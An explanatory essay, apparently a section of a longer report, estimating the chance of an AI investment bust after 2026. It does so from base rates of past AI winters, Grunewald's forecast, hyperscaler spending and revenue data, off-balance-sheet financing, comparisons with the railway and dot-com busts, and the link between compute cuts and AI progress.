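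Neural networks advanced mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a practical way to train networks with several layers, which adjusts each connection by working backwards from errors in the output. Bell Labs applied the method to handwritten digits, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques. A conference on neural networks that began in 1987 had grown much larger than AAAI's by the 2010s.

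This work shows that progress continued during the winter, but the work probably did little to offset AI's losses at the time. Speech recognition and some neural-network research were already included in DARPA's shrinking AI budget. Despite a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, so they cannot have replaced much of the money or attendance AI had lost.

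## What do the past winters say about the chance of a bust in AI investment now?

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate and adjust it for what is unusual about the present. They first have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable, and for AI winters the base rate depends heavily on that choice. The percentages in the next two subsections are rough illustrations, not published estimates.

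### Counting years

AI has existed as a named field for about 70 years, since 1956. Suppose a winter is equally likely to begin in any year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with short records, gives the yearly chance as (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of years on record and k is the number of winters. The formula in effect adds two imaginary years, one in which a winter began and one in which none did, so an event that has never happened still gets a chance above zero. If the yearly chance is p, the chance that at least one winter begins within five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

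| Winters counted (k) | Who might count this way | Yearly chance | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Conventional histories | 3 ÷ 72 = 4.2% | 19% |
| 1 | Haigh, who rejects the first winter | 2 ÷ 72 = 2.8% | 13% |
| 0 | Anyone who requires proof that AI investment halved | 1 ÷ 72 = 1.4% | 7% |

There seem to be no figures for total AI investment in either period, so the zero in the last row means only that nobody has shown that investment halved. Sales of Lisp machines and expert systems may well have fallen by more than half, as staff numbers at Symbolics did. The 19% in the top row is probably a little low, because it counts years when a winter was already under way and a new one could not begin. Leaving out those dozen or so years raises it to about 23%.

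### Counting booms

We can learn little about 2026 from years in which few investors cared about AI. A winter by definition follows a period of high expectations, so we could count booms instead of years. On the conventional account, both earlier booms ended in a winter, which gives a chance of (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 75%, that the current one will too. If Haigh is right that the first boom did not end in a winter, the formula gives 50%.

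The 75% is the chance that the present boom ends in a winter at some point, while the 19% in the table covers only the next five years. Spreading the 75% evenly over the next 20 years also gives about 19% for the next five, but spreading it over ten years gives 38%. We can't tell which period to use from only two past booms.

The 70-year record is less informative than its length suggests, because a winter began in only two of those years. If the true yearly chance of a winter starting were 1%, a record of that length would contain exactly two winters about 12% of the time, compared with about 13% if the chance were 6%. The record is therefore almost as likely under one rate as the other, yet a 1% rate implies a 5% chance of a winter within five years, while a 6% rate implies 27%. The boom count is even weaker evidence, because the formula gives its two imaginary cases as much weight as the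 two real ones.

### A forecast from 2023

In March 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance, estimated a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. Even the lowest base rate was higher, at about 10%. Laplace's rule gives that figure for the seven years after 2023, given no proven halving in the previous 67.

Grunewald was answering William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI systems were unreliable, would soon reach hardware limits and would not make enough money. Grunewald thought the earlier winters had happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, and that it was now producing them. Errors were most common in the newest abilities and became rarer as those abilities matured. Grunewald also expected hardware to keep improving, and thought ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable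 within a year or two. Self-driving cars had disappointed people for years, but investment in them did not seem to have fallen much, which suggested a milder outcome than a winter.

In a comment under the forecast, Grunewald conceded that the threshold covered more than what people would call a "winter". Investment could halve and AI could still transform the economy within five years, and few people would call that a winter. The implied chance of a real winter was therefore lower than 5%.

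Recent official warnings are harder to test. At the Federal Reserve's October 2026 meeting, almost all participants discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint investors, according to the Chinese news report *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026). The passages it quotes give no probability, size or date, so nobody can compare the warning with Grunewald's 5% or check it later.

### Spending and revenue in late 2026

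AI investment has so far risen, whereas it fell in the past winters. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, nearly three times their 2024 total. Much of this money goes into data centres and their chips, but not all of it pays for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only about 65% of the company's capital spending.

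The research firm TrendForce uses a wider count that adds Oracle and four Chinese companies. It expects all nine companies together to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Spending is growing so fast that a halving would be weak evidence of a winter. If the nine companies cut their spending in half after 2026, they would still spend about $480 billion a year, slightly more than in 2025.

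The spending is straining free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and capital spending. The four American companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald still expects the four to spend about $1 trillion combined in 2027, and their managers have told investors to expect a clear increase.

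AI revenue is large too, but OpenAI's has stopped growing for the moment. The company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Annualised revenue is partly a projection from recent use, so it can overstate what customers will pay over a year.

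OpenAI's costs have kept rising. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company is on course to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030 and has cut its latest fundraising target to $20 billion. Those commitments average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. Grunewald's expectation of quick profits has not come true, at least for OpenAI, but investment rose anyway.

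OpenAI's trouble may not extend to the whole industry. Insiders blamed it on a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, while OpenAI's rival Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market flotation ever. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports a quarterly operating loss of $567 million for Anthropic and $13.5 billion for OpenAI. If customers are moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI could fail without a fall in total demand. Its suppliers would still have to find other customers for the capacity it had promised to use.

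### Old and new funders

In the late 1980s a single DARPA official, Jacob Schwartz, could do a lot of damage to AI research by cutting funding, because the researchers who lost it had few other sources. No one person has that power now, because several of the world's richest companies decide separately how much to spend, and most can draw on profits from advertising, software or retail. This probably makes a sudden collapse less likely than it was when a few public agencies paid for most research.

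Today's products also have a much broader market than expert systems, which served narrow tasks. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, though others have questioned that number and many of the users pay nothing. Still, a product with hundreds of millions of regular users is unlikely to disappear the way Lisp machines did, even if the company behind it has to charge more or find a buyer.

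However, the new funders are less independent of one another than they look. A chipmaker may invest in an AI laboratory or cloud company, which then uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker books the sale as revenue, its share price may rise, and it can then finance another customer. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make it hard to judge how much demand is real. Alphabet and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic and record gains when its value rises. A fall in the value of one AI company could therefore lower the reported profits of the companies that supply its computing power.

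Debt makes the links tighter. A technology company may agree to lease a data centre that a developer has not yet built. The developer borrows the construction money against the promised rent, and under American accounting rules the lease stays off the technology company's balance sheet until the building goes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana works in a similar way. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owned 80% of the joint venture behind it, and this kept the debt off Meta's books. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, and the Federal Reserve more than $3 trillion at seven. The two banks used different methods and counted different companies, so the gap between their totals does not show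 growth.

Such contracts could make a bust slower to start. Google alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases, which it cannot simply cancel after one bad quarter. But contracts also keep companies building after demand weakens, which would leave more unused capacity and larger losses. The Information has reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the hidden debt to move gradually onto the companies' balance sheets and worsen their credit ratings.

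A bust now would do damage far beyond AI because the sums are much larger. Companies invested about $1 billion in AI in 1985, or about $3 billion in today's money. The four American companies now spend that much in less than a day and a half. Their planned spending for 2026 equals more than 2% of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. Hardly anyone outside the field had reason to notice DARPA's cuts, but a cut of several hundred billion dollars would hit builders, chipmakers and power suppliers, along with anyone whose pension fund holds their shares or bonds.

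Together, these differences probably make a collapse of interest in AI less likely than in 1987, but a financial loss much more harmful. Their effect on the chance of a short, sharp fall in investment is less clear. Spending that has doubled in a year can also drop quickly, especially once it depends on lenders.

### Railways and the dot-com bust

Earlier infrastructure booms may be better comparisons than the AI winters for a fall in investment on this scale. In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors funded far more lines than could make a profit. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. In the dot-com bust, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. US venture capital investment, which is closer to what Grunewald's threshold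 measures, fell by roughly 80% from 2000 to 2003.

These drawdowns are useful for judging how bad a bust might be, but not how likely one is. People remember the railways and the dot-com companies because they crashed, so counting only such cases would give a bust rate near 100% whatever the true chance. A fair count would also include booms that faded gently, which are easier to overlook.

Both busts also involved technologies that succeeded. Trains kept running on the new lines, and internet use grew while the Nasdaq fell. The ECB similarly warns, as 潇湘 reports, that an AI boom built on credit could cause overcapacity and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. But idle AI equipment would lose its usefulness sooner than a railway embankment. About 65% of Google's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which the company generally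 expects to last six years.

### A funding bust and a technical slowdown

An AI company's revenue can stall while its models improve. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November 2026. Yet its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). OpenAI took the test text from its own codebase, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of text. Broader indicators of capability did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

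Progress also depends on more than the size of a training run. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. The older Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

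Laboratories still need the money. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, and each trial takes computer time.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model of this process, with the rate of software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour is research work by people or AI, and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If a laboratory lost half its compute but no labour, progress would slow by about 27%, since 0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73. If it lost half of both, progress would slow by 50%. The second case may be closer to the truth where AI does much of the research, because AI workers need computing power too. The exponents are assumptions, but in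 this model even a severe cut slows progress without ending it.

Halving investment would not necessarily halve computing power, because investment is the money spent in a year, while computing power comes from equipment that companies have bought over several years. If the nine cloud companies halved their spending in 2027, they would still spend roughly as much on equipment as in 2025, and most of their existing servers would keep running. Total computing power could therefore keep growing through the first years of a bust. A laboratory that rents its computers could fare much worse, because it can lose access to them as soon as it stops paying.

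The opposite sequence is possible too. Models could stop improving while businesses were still learning to use the existing ones, and that might keep revenue growing for years. Investors who had expected much better models could still sell, so a technical slowdown might cause a financial bust while more people were using AI than ever. Rapid technical progress could also reduce spending. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If use grew by less than that, the company would need fewer chips, and investment could fall.
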